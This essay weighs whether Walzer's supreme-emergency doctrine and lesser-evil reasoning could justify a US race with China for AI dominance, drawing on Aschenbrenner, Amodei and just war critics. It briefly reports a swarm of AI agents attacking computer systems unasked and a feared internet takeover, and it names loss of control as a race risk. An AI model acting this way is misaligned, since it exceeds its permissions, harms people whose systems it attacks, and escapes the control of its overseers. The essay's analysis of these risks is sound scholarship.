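# Supreme emergency and lesser-evil arguments for a nation racing to AI dominance

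## The argument for winning the AI race

The racing argument is that a state may, or even must, seek a decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI), because a rival would otherwise gain that lead and use it to dominate everyone else. The state is nearly always the United States, sometimes together with its allies, and the rival is nearly always China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Versions of the argument appear in essays by people from the leading AI companies, in those companies' policy papers, and in remarks by American officials, including the president.

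The more careful advocates of winning the AI race admit that a race is dangerous but hold that losing it would be worse. States have long reasoned this way about war, claiming that a terrible enough danger permits acts that would otherwise be wrong. The political philosopher Michael Walzer calls the extreme case a supreme emergency.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate all others. A country can be well ahead in stealth aircraft and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, since its rivals can make up the difference elsewhere.

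Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because the system runs as so many copies, a state that had it would gain a whole population of researchers, and could set some of them to work on building better AI. People in the field call that loop recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion.

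### The five steps

Advocates rarely lay the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival will gain that advantage unless we gain it first.
3. The rival would use it to dominate others, which would be a disaster.
4. No milder means would prevent this.
5. Our winning, with all the risks of the race, is the lesser evil.

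Steps 1 to 3 are predictions, step 4 compares policies, and step 5 is a moral judgement that depends on the other four. Step 2 is a stronger claim than it looks, because it leaves out the possibility that nobody gains a decisive advantage. That could happen if the technology turns out to be less decisive than expected, if the two sides stay close, or if they agree to stop short of it. So someone can believe that China is racing as fast as it can and still reject step 2.

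The uncertainties also compound. If someone gives each of the first four steps an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The argument could still succeed, since a 41 percent chance of global tyranny would be alarming enough. But step 5 must then weigh the risks of the race, which the racing state runs in every case, against a danger that arises in fewer than half of them.

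### Aschenbrenner's version

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an early statement of the argument and the most complete one. It contains all five steps.

Aschenbrenner supports step 1 with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might give as great an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks this would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones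 could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

This argument combines an analogy with an extrapolation, and Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow progress. The argument depends most on the claim about nuclear weapons, because a state can't simply dictate to a rival that can still destroy its cities, even if the rival is poorer and weaker.

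His case for step 2 rests more on what China could do than on what it was doing when he wrote. He rated Chinese models in 2024 as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. But he argued that China could make good enough chips, had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal whatever else it needed, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He recommended that Americans assume a full Chinese effort was coming.

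On step 3, he observes that past dictatorships always ended, often because soldiers or subjects turned on the ruler. A robotic army and police force would not turn on the ruler. He says he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. But he worries about the party's record, including its treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong, combined with a power that could make its rule permanent. He also thinks that anyone who holds such power, dictator or not, will find it hard not to use it.

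He gives step 4 one paragraph and a footnote. A safety treaty "seems fanciful" to him because either side could break out of it too easily. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI decides the race, the side that cheated would win it. This is a serious point, but it depends on step 1. The less decisive a short lead is, the less either side gains by cheating, and the better a treaty's chances.

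On step 5, Aschenbrenner thinks racing is dangerous. He expects the danger to be greatest in a neck-and-neck race, where neither side dares to slow down and each has strong incentives to attack the other's computing clusters before it pulls away. His remedy is a "healthy lead", say two years, part of which the leader can spend on safety work. A two-month lead would leave no time for it. Once an American victory is certain, the United States would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation. He thinks this agreement has to come after the race.

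### The argument in government

Parts of this reasoning soon appeared in official documents. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, with the stated aim of global technological dominance. Much of the plan is industrial policy, such as faster construction of data centres, lighter regulation, and exports of American chips and models. Neither document makes the argument step by step, as Aschenbrenner does.

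The remarks of September 2026 are blunter. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. At the same event, he added that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing comes out on top, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In June, he had already ranked a Chinese lead as the biggest risk, according to the headline of *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). Taken literally, these statements set no limit on step 5, because if nothing else matters once China wins, hardly any downside of racing could count as too great.

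President Trump's position is different, though it leads to the same policy. On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports his view that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, and that winning would help with the risks. Someone who believes the dangers are unreal does not need a lesser-evil argument, because there is nothing for step 5 to excuse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closer to the usual argument. He wanted "some guardrails" but did not want to lose the edge over China, which he called a national security threat.

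It is hard to tell how firmly the administration holds step 4. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump cast the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy. This seems to support Aschenbrenner's pessimism about agreements, but the two governments agreed that same month on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent himself announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this would stop either country from building anything, but Bessent was by then pursuing at least one milder means alongside the race.

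### Anthropic and Amodei

AI companies have made more elaborate versions of the argument. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that if one country's military had the "country of geniuses" and others had nothing similar, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He is less sure than Aschenbrenner that nuclear deterrence would fail, but says the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also gives an argument for step 1 that doesn't depend on any particular weapon. He says that because each generation of AI helps build the next, the leader may keep pulling further ahead.

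He would sell the CCP no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and he would give democracies the AI they need to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. A coalition of democracies with "predominance" in powerful AI could then contain the autocracies as well as defend itself. But he wants to arm democracies "carefully and within limits". He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as wholly illegitimate, and lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among those who might abuse such power. On step 4, he says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons.

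Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026 with two scenarios for the year 2028, sets the desired lead at 12 to 24 months in the capabilities of the best models. It would secure that lead through compute, the advanced chips that train and run AI. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It attributes the closeness of Chinese labs, then at least several months behind, to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which here means using the answers of American models to train Chinese ones. It argues that closing those channels will widen the lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, which would hold back its competitors and protect its own models from copying, and that is a reason to check the figures.

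By September 2026 Amodei was also asking the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies and then, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once, whatever others did. According to the summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), he wrote a second essay at the end of November proposing a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI, and government power to block a training run.

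Amodei still makes the racing argument, but he now draws a different conclusion from it. He says that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and that not building the technology might hand it to authoritarian powers. But if an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, as he believes, then the lesser evil still includes staying ahead but no longer includes speed for its own sake. Export controls can help keep the lead by slowing the other side.

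### A lead or dominance

The advocates want different things. Amodei and Anthropic mostly talk about a lead, and the May paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The Action Plan refers to dominance, and Trump talks about winning. Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to be safe, followed by a settlement that the loser cannot refuse.

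The distinction is hard to maintain. Aschenbrenner writes that "a couple years of lead on superintelligence would mean complete dominance". Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is roughly the same, and its favourable scenario has an American advantage that is "overwhelming" and still growing. If step 1 is true, anyone who calls for such a lead is calling for the means to dominate, whatever they intend to do with it. And if a lead of that size would *not* let the United States dominate China, it is unclear why the same lead would let China dominate the world. China's government might well use a given advantage worse than America's would, but that is a claim about step 3 and doesn't support step 1.

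In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges Amodei on this gap. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Finally, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those factors. This last question is a difficulty for every version of the argument, because the more powerful the technology in step 1, the greater the risk to be counted in step 5.

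The fear behind step 2 is similar in some ways. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the worry among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. If that model is right, the fear is rational, and so is wanting an agreement that both sides can verify. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, also drew on the Manhattan Project, but to warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

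### The tests of just war theory

Just war theorists have studied for centuries whether a danger of this kind justifies such risks. They seek a position between pacifists, who think no war can be justified, and those who think morality has no place in war. Their theory covers the resort to war (*jus ad bellum*), conduct during it (*jus in bello*), and what the parties, above all the victor, owe after it ends (*jus post bellum*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six usual tests for the resort to war. The war must have a just cause, meaning that it aims to avert the right kind of injury. A legitimate authority must fight it, with the right intention and a reasonable prospect of success. The good it achieves must outweigh the harm (proportionality), and there must be no less harmful way to achieve the just cause (necessity, or last resort). During the war, each act must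 also meet the tests of proportionality and necessity, and intentionally attacking civilians is prohibited.

People often confuse proportionality with necessity. Proportionality compares an act with letting the threat come about, while necessity compares it with every other option that might avert or reduce the threat. Killing an attacker who threatens someone's life is proportionate, but if the victim could stop the attack by knocking the attacker out, killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Step 5 is largely a claim of proportionality and step 4 a claim of last resort. An official who shows that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one has therefore addressed only proportionality, and still has to justify racing over export controls, a slowdown that both sides can verify, or a rough balance between the two countries.

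Both tests also have to allow for uncertainty, usually by weighting each possible harm by its probability, taking into account the chance that the threat never materialises. Most philosophers in this field then give more weight to harm that an agent directly causes than to harm it fails to prevent, and more to intended harm than to side effects, rather than simply adding up the harms on each side.

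The comparison with war is useful, even though training an AI model is not an attack on anyone, because a race exposes people all over the world to serious risks, and most of them have no say in it. One risk is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can correct them any longer. Harming these people needs a justification in peace as much as in war. The encyclopedia's entry also takes a position that favours the racing argument, treating only proportionality and necessity as strictly required, on the ground that a war which badly fails the other tests may still be the least awful choice available.

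## Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency and its critics

The ban on intentionally killing civilians is one of the strictest rules in just war theory. In chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that a country in terrible enough danger may break even this rule. He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it to describe Britain's position early in the Second World War. Churchill's government broke the rule when it sent the Royal Air Force (RAF) to bomb German cities with their inhabitants as a target. Walzer returned to the subject in a later essay, "Emergency Ethics".

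The doctrine is about how a country may fight a war it is already in, so applying it to a peacetime competition requires a further argument. International law also does not recognise the exception. Bellamy pointed out in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004) that the leaders of almost a hundred states would face charges at the International Criminal Court if they ordered direct attacks on civilians, whatever their reason.

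### The two conditions

For Walzer, an emergency is supreme only if the danger is imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Bellamy takes imminence to mean that the danger is already present, not just feared in the future, and so close that leaders can meet it only by attacking the innocent. Walzer thinks no threat permits such attacks while other means of fighting and winning remain.

The condition about the kind of danger excludes most wars. Nearly every country at war believes it is in great danger, but the loser usually gives up some territory, pays reparations or makes political concessions. Walzer expects a country to accept such a defeat rather than massacre civilians to avoid it. A Nazi victory would have been far worse. According to *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz 2011), the British government feared that the Nazis would rule most of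 Europe, exterminate some peoples and reduce others to something close to slavery, and it saw Britain as the only remaining obstacle.

Walzer requires both conditions to hold at the same time, so he defends only the early bombing. In his account, Britain stood alone in the second half of 1940 and had no other way to hold off defeat. The case for using the bombers was stronger the more certain a German victory seemed without them. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had suffered its first reversals. Nazism was as horrifying as before, but its victory was no longer imminent, so the justification lapsed. Walzer therefore rejects most of the bombing, which continued almost until the end of the war, including the destruction of Dresden. He also condemns the atomic attacks on Japan, because the United States was not facing defeat in 1945.

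### Why the community counts for so much

Walzer grants that a person under attack may not save himself by killing an innocent bystander, so he has to explain why a state may kill innocent people to save itself. At one point he suggests that "perhaps it is only a matter of arithmetic", since a state protects so many more lives. But his main answer is that nothing matters more in international society than whether political communities survive and stay free, because their members share a way of life that they inherited and hope to pass on. "Emergency Ethics" adds Edmund Burke's picture of the political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Walzer writes that a threat to the "ongoingness" of that partnership threatens a greater loss than any we can imagine, short of the destruction of humanity. He applies this argument to a single threatened nation as well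 as to a whole continent, though "not without hesitation and worry".

Many philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls evaluative individualists, reject the premise because they think a group matters morally only through what it contributes to its members' well-being. In *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, Reiner (2015) notes that critics have often accused Walzer of putting communities above individuals, and reinterprets his argument as one based on what makes up a person's identity. If belonging to a community is part of who someone is, destroying the community wrongs each member, and Walzer need not treat the group as a separate being with its own interests.

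That makes the value of communities easier to accept, but does not show how many outsiders' lives a community is worth. Suppose a government could save a small community from extinction only by killing far more people, spread so thinly over other communities that none would die out. Walzer's reasoning seems to permit this, since no way of life would end. Anyone who finds this monstrous must give more weight to the number of deaths, and less to a community's survival, than Walzer does.

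### Dirty hands

Walzer does not think an emergency makes the killing of civilians innocent. He had worked out the reason a few years before the book, in *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973), which discusses two politicians. The first is a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local boss. The second is a leader who has won office by promising to end a colonial war, and who learns that a captured rebel probably knows where bombs set to go off within a day are hidden in apartment buildings. The leader orders the man tortured, although he believes torture is always wrong.

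In both cases Walzer thinks the politician does what he ought to do and is still guilty. We want a candidate with scruples to make the deal, because he knows it is wrong. A politician who felt no guilt would be pretending his hands were clean, and one who refused would be failing in the duties of an office he had chosen to seek. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces this idea to Machiavelli and credits Walzer with its present popularity.

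The bombing of Germany is the extreme case. On Walzer's account, Churchill's government was right to order it and also committed a crime by doing so. Walzer even approves of the government's refusal after the war to honour Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command.

Primoratz thinks Walzer's position need not seem paradoxical. Moral requirements often conflict, and usually one outweighs the other. Someone who follows the weightier one acts rightly, all things considered, but still has reason to regret the wrong done in doing so. Philosophers normally reserve "dilemma" for conflicts in which the two requirements weigh the same and there is no right answer. Walzer's leaders have a right answer, so the conflict they face is hard but is not a dilemma in this sense.

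This resolves the logical problem, but it may not capture everything Walzer wanted, because a leader who merely regrets an act has less to answer for than one who is guilty of it. Guilt gives the public grounds to refuse honours and demand an account. But it can restrain leaders only if they expect to be held accountable, and Bellamy doubts that it restrains them much. Walzer says that binding rules give way in extreme cases, while a strict realist says that no rules bind a state in such cases. Bellamy grants that these theories differ but is not sure that they lead to different conduct.

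### How terrible the danger must be

The philosopher C.A.J. Coady considers the idea of supreme emergency "too elastic". According to Lowy, in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, he worries that an extremely significant permission depends on subjective views of what counts as an emergency. Stephen Nathanson makes the complaint more precise, in an argument that Primoratz sets out at length. Walzer appeals to horror and to the threat to civilised values when he writes about the Nazis. But Japanese forces committed systematic, large-scale atrocities in the same war, and Walzer does not count these as a supreme emergency. Survivors' accounts of the bombed German and Japanese cities are horrifying too. Nathanson adds that many Americans would have found the phrase "supreme emergency" quite apt after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the attacks fell far short of Walzer's standard.

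Elsewhere Walzer uses a stricter test, which requires a threat to enslave or exterminate a nation. Nathanson agrees that this test is clear enough, but he argues that Britain itself did not face such a threat and that people facing lesser disasters will claim the exemption anyway.

Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that the doctrine is "tightly cabined". Only a nation fighting a just war may use it, and only if the attacks are necessary to avoid a defeat that is imminent and morally disastrous. Those conditions exclude the American case, since al-Qaeda could not have defeated the United States. It would be odd to blame a rule for every false claim people make under it. The complaint about elasticity therefore applies more to Walzer's language than to his conditions, though "morally disastrous" still needs a definition.

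Primoratz finds four different standards for a supreme emergency in Walzer's writings: a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism for many peoples, the extermination or enslavement of one people, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. He cannot make sense of a threat to morality itself, because even prisoners and guards in the Nazi and Soviet camps went on making moral judgements. He finds "survival and freedom" ambiguous, since it may mean only a state's independence. He thinks the loss of independence is deplorable if the state is legitimate, but does not justify killing civilians on a large scale.

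He also leaves out enslavement, because the word covers everything from ancient slavery to Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and because enslaved people can always hope for freedom, while the dead cannot come back. The second reason would weaken if a tyranny could make itself permanent, as some advocates of the AI race fear. He keeps extermination and adds the expulsion of a whole people from its land, since a people without a homeland can hardly keep up its way of life. He calls these two cases "moral disaster" and holds that deliberately killing civilians is never justified in any other case.

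Primoratz's test is much easier to apply than Walzer's, but it counts expulsion and not slavery. Some forms of slavery are so brutal that this distinction is hard to justify. He also has to give up the case that made the doctrine persuasive, the bombing of Germany. He does so readily, and has elsewhere called that bombing an unmitigated atrocity.

### Who may claim the exemption

Coady also objects that Walzer favours states. Walzer had argued that terrorism by non-state groups is never justified, because in a liberal democracy they have other ways to press their claims, and against a totalitarian state terrorism is bound to fail. But the second argument would also apply to the RAF's attacks on German civilians, since Nazi Germany was a totalitarian state and the attacks were terrorism by any definition that does not exempt governments. If Britain could claim an emergency, Coady asks, why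 not an insurgent group acting for a threatened people? And if insurgents can, why not a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend, or a desperate individual? The exemption seems plausible only while it is extremely rare, and each new claimant makes it less plausible. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

Walzer later conceded, in a note added to a reprinted essay, that a group other than a state might be justified in using terrorism to prevent genocide, though he said that no recent terrorist campaign had been waged under that threat. Primoratz goes further and gives the exemption to peoples instead of states. He thinks this keeps it from extending to corporations and individuals, because a people, unlike a company, provides the framework for its members' whole lives and connects them to a shared past and future. This seems to be a good answer to Coady, and it requires only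 that Walzer apply his own reasoning about communities consistently.

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers the harder case of whether the idea applies neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too. Bellamy gives the example of Serbs in the 1990s, who had reasons, from their own point of view, to believe that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would bring massacre and expulsion. They could have argued that this danger overrode the rights of Bosnian and Kosovar civilians. Bellamy does not find this argument very plausible, but he thinks anyone who accepts Walzer's doctrine has to consider it.

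Lund's condition that the nation must be fighting a just war would exclude aggressors. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of Walzer's theory, in which the rules on how to fight bind both sides equally, whichever has the just cause. If the exemption is one of those rules, both sides should have it. Restricting it to the just side would also restrain no one in practice, because each side normally believes its own cause is just.

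Waldron reads Walzer in a way that avoids part of this difficulty. On this reading, Walzer is exploring what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make restraint workable have broken down. He is not proposing a change to the laws of war, so neither side would have a new legal right to claim. But leaders would still want to know what they may do, and that moral question would still be the same for both sides.

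Waldron also asks whether the stakes must be the end of a society or of a whole civilisation. John Rawls, who accepted a version of the exemption and used it to condemn the atomic attacks on Japan, leaned towards civilisation. He stressed the danger that Nazism posed to constitutional democracy and to civilised life everywhere. For Walzer, a threat to the survival of one community is enough. Because Rawls's test refers to democracy, it is less neutral between enemies than a test based only on survival.

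### Whether Britain had to bomb

Bellamy attacks Walzer's example. Britain had considerable help in 1940 from Australia, Canada and India, and from partisans in occupied Europe, so it was not alone. The emergency also did not force the government into bombing cities. The RAF had favoured the idea for more than twenty years. In 1918 the chief of the air staff, Frederick Sykes, was already recommending bombing crowded industrial centres to break the workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF after the First World War, said that the army aimed to defeat the enemy's army, while the air force aimed to defeat the enemy nation.

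Other strategies were available. Between 1931 and 1934 the RAF officer John Slessor lectured on using aircraft to support ground troops by attacking supply lines, communications and headquarters. American air forces attacked supply lines to great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy argues that the government would have had a much wider choice in 1940 if Slessor's views had prevailed over Trenchard's.

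He also denies that the bombing worked. German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942, though this figure alone does not settle the matter, since output might have grown even faster without the raids. His stronger argument is that damage to factories and morale takes effect slowly, if at all, so it could do little against an army about to invade. Britain survived in 1940 and 1941 because the German air force failed to win control of the skies over Britain.

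Walzer has a partial reply. He knew that other courses were open, and called his version of events a "morally important fantasy". He claims only that bombing cities would have been justified if it had been the only way to stop the Nazis. A government also has to choose among the options it has. If earlier planners neglected the alternatives, they deserve blame, but their successors had to work with the air force they inherited.

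The reply preserves the principle but leaves it without an example, which is a serious loss because Walzer illustrates the doctrine with one case. Bellamy's history also shows how a false emergency can arise without anyone lying. An institution prepares for years to do one thing, and when a crisis arrives, that is the option it can offer.

Coady raises a different historical objection, that Walzer judges the danger of 1940 by what people learned later. He argues that British leaders at the time saw Hitler as a dangerous wrongdoer and persecutor of Jews, but not yet as someone carrying out a genocide. Lowy answers that the signs were "loud and clear". The Nuremberg laws had taken away German Jews' citizenship rights, Hitler had spoken publicly in 1937 about eliminating Jews from German society, and the international press had widely reported the pogrom of November 1938. This evidence shows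 that the nature of the regime was not hidden but, as Lowy accepts, it does not fully explain why the war cabinet chose to bomb.

Walzer and Primoratz disagree about how sure leaders must be before they resort to killing in a supreme emergency. Walzer thinks that leaders cannot calculate probabilities in such a crisis. They should study the situation, take the best advice and then "wager" a definite crime against an "immeasurable evil". Primoratz objects that Walzer takes the enormity of the danger seriously but overlooks the enormity of the means. He says leaders must not go ahead without very strong reasons to believe that the killing will work and that nothing else will.

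Primoratz is more persuasive here. If an evil is immeasurable, then even a tiny chance of averting it would outweigh any finite crime, and the requirement that the crime be necessary would lose its force. The same problem affects any claim that nothing else would matter if a rival won the AI race. Walzer could answer that a people facing destruction cannot wait for proof, but Primoratz asks only for strong reasons, and the people who would die if the wager were mistaken are owed at least that.

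### Tragedy, excuse and the lesser evil

Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer's ethics of war, thinks every option a government has in a supreme emergency is wrong. A government that kills enemy civilians commits murder, and one that refuses fails to protect its own people from murder. Orend calls this a moral tragedy. He compares the government to a man who, facing a killer, grabs a bystander and uses him as a shield. We can't justify what the man does, but we might excuse it, because terror drives him to act on instinct. Countries in mortal danger will likewise do whatever they can to survive.

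Primoratz replies that governments make such decisions in committees, which discuss and compare the alternatives and keep records. The records of Churchill's government show people deliberating, and a minister overcome by terror would have been sent out of the room. So duress might excuse a soldier on the battlefield, but it would rarely excuse a cabinet.

Orend's claim that both options are wrong does not depend on the excuse, and someone could keep it while dropping the talk of instinct. But he also gives rules for acting in an emergency, which he presents as rules of prudence: treat extreme measures as a last resort, announce them publicly, appeal to other countries for help, act with the right intention, and have a reasonable chance of success. Some make little sense as prudence, since a public announcement may warn the enemy, but they make good sense as moral rules. If morality can still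 be used to rank the options, then it still offers guidance in an emergency.

Walzer's critics have also questioned whether the lesser evil explains the exemption. Benbaji's *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* credits Daniel Statman with a powerful argument that this explanation does not account for an essential feature of the doctrine. Statman has also observed that people usually take the exemption to permit attacks on members of the group behind the threat, but not on innocent bystanders. Hardly anyone would say that Britain could have bombed a Swedish city, even if that would have stopped Hitler. Because a Swedish child and a German child are equally innocent, a comparison of harms alone cannot explain why the exemption would permit killing only the German child.

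A defender of the lesser evil can answer that bystanders are not exempt either if the danger is great enough. This answer is consistent, but it makes the doctrine far more alarming, especially for countries that have no part in the conflict. The alternative is to say that the civilians of the guilty state share its guilt, which contradicts the reason for protecting civilians.

### An absolute ban

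Coady, Nathanson and Bellamy all conclude that the ban on targeting civilians should have no exceptions. Bellamy argues that Walzer cannot call the rights of civilians fundamental and then let a calculation of benefits override them. Walzer invites this objection by describing his view as "the utilitarianism of extremity". Primoratz answers that utilitarians believe *only* consequences count, and that someone who rejects utilitarianism can still give consequences some weight. Lund likewise finds the doctrine consistent with Walzer's view that morality has several independent sources. Primoratz and Lund are right that Walzer does not contradict himself, but he still needs to explain at what point consequences override the rights of civilians, and why. Every form of threshold deontology, the view that moral prohibitions hold until the harm at stake passes a very high threshold, faces the same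 problem.

Absolutists must also explain what a community that is about to be destroyed may do. Bellamy answers with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It forbids intending harm to civilians but permits harm that an attacker merely foresees, provided that the harm is not the means to victory and that the good achieved outweighs it. In a supreme emergency, Bellamy would let pilots fly higher for their own safety, even though more bombs would miss, and let soldiers fire without first checking for civilians. He would also permit almost any amount of unintended destruction around a sufficiently important military target, and perhaps even small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops.

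This gives a desperate government much freedom, so it is fair to ask what the ban still protects. Bellamy admits he cannot prove that fewer civilians would die, but he expects so because governments would at least give up raids on city centres and the cycles of revenge that follow them.

Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, questions the distinction between intended and foreseen killing. Neu argues that if leaders have moral reasons to act in ways they know will kill innocent people, they are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths. On this view, if there are any supreme emergencies of Walzer's kind, every justified war is one. Supreme emergencies would then no longer be rare, and Coady thought the category's appeal came from its rarity. But Neu does show that deaths described as side effects still need substantial justification, and this applies to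 policies that impose grave risks as much as to bombing.

Absolutists also warn that once a rule has one justified exception, people will claim unjustified ones. Primoratz thinks the strength of this slippery-slope argument depends on how much harm keeping the rule would do. He imagines telling a people who face extermination, and have only one way to prevent it, that they must accept their fate because other governments might misuse the precedent. That would be a poor reason to give them. His example assumes, however, that the people know they are in this situation. The slippery-slope argument concerns governments that wrongly believe they are, and a rule without exceptions may still restrain them better than one with a carefully defined exception.

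### Dangers without an enemy

Walzer designed the doctrine for wars, but a plague or an asteroid can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. Suppose that a deadly new influenza virus is emerging among poor farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks. The authorities can stop it only by confining the farmers or forcing them to take a vaccine that is sometimes lethal. The farmers have attacked nobody and do not even know of the danger. If what matters is the survival of a community, Walzer's reasoning seems to apply here even though there is no enemy.

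The doctrine would then apply on both sides of some decisions, since a government's measures against an enemy can create a danger of the other kind, as an AI race would if it ended in a loss of control over AI. Walzer sets one limit: the response must not cause an even worse disaster. But leaders in an emergency have little time and poor information, so this limit is hardest to apply when it matters most. Before the first atomic explosion, American scientists seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere. Their calculations ruled it out, and everyone else had to depend on those calculations being correct.

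## Whether a rival's AI lead would be a supreme emergency

Walzer's doctrine excuses a government for breaking the rules of war in a supreme emergency, but building AI doesn't break them, since a government can build data centres and train models without attacking anyone. Anyone who calls a rival's lead in AI a supreme emergency therefore has to say which forbidden acts it would permit. They also have to show that the danger is imminent and of the right kind, as Walzer requires, that nothing milder would avert it, and that the acts would work.

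Philosophers do not seem to have applied this test to an AI race at length, so the application below is original and critics have not yet checked it for mistakes.

### What a race would need to excuse

A country that races exposes the whole world to the risk of catastrophe, and almost none of the people at risk have agreed to it. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that governments might race anyway because only the winner gets supremacy, while everyone shares the risk of extinction. A government that looks only at its own prospects will therefore accept that risk as part of racing.

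The racing government doesn't intend anyone's death, so it might argue that it needs no exemption from a rule against intentional killing. A side effect is easier to justify than a bombing, but the doctrine of double effect still requires the good to outweigh the unintended harm. The race also endangers people in neutral countries, such as Sweden, as much as people in the rival country, China.

Sabotage and attack more obviously need an excuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states discourage each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to avert such attacks. They could include air strikes, cyberattacks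 and assassinations, and the attacker could keep many of them secret. Assassinating engineers would come closest to Walzer's own case, since most engineers are civilians.

A state might also use its lead to disarm others. An article in Lawfare gives the example of a nuclear power whose AGI disables another country's arsenal. The nuclear power could then threaten a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation.

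The remaining candidate is setting aside safeguards at home. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Something milder has already happened in practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

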